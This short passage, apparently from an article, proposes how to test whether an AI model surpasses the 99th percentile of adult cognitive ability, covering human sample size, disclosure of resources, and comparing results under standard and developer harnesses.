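A convincing test could build on Google DeepMind's plan to give a representative sample of adults the same private tests as the AI. It would need to cover the full range of cognitive abilities, including memory across sessions and working with other people, and some tasks would need formats that no developer had trained for. A sample of 5,000 adults would include about 50 in the top 1 percent, enough to locate the 99th percentile to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

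The testers would also have to publish the time, money, tools and number of attempts each side had. They should test each model with both a standard harness and its developer's own, because the results can differ as much as they did for Astra. If a model's average across all the abilities were above the 99th percentile with both harnesses, it would be reasonable to say it had crossed the threshold. If it passed only with the developer's harness, the claim would apply to the model and its software together.
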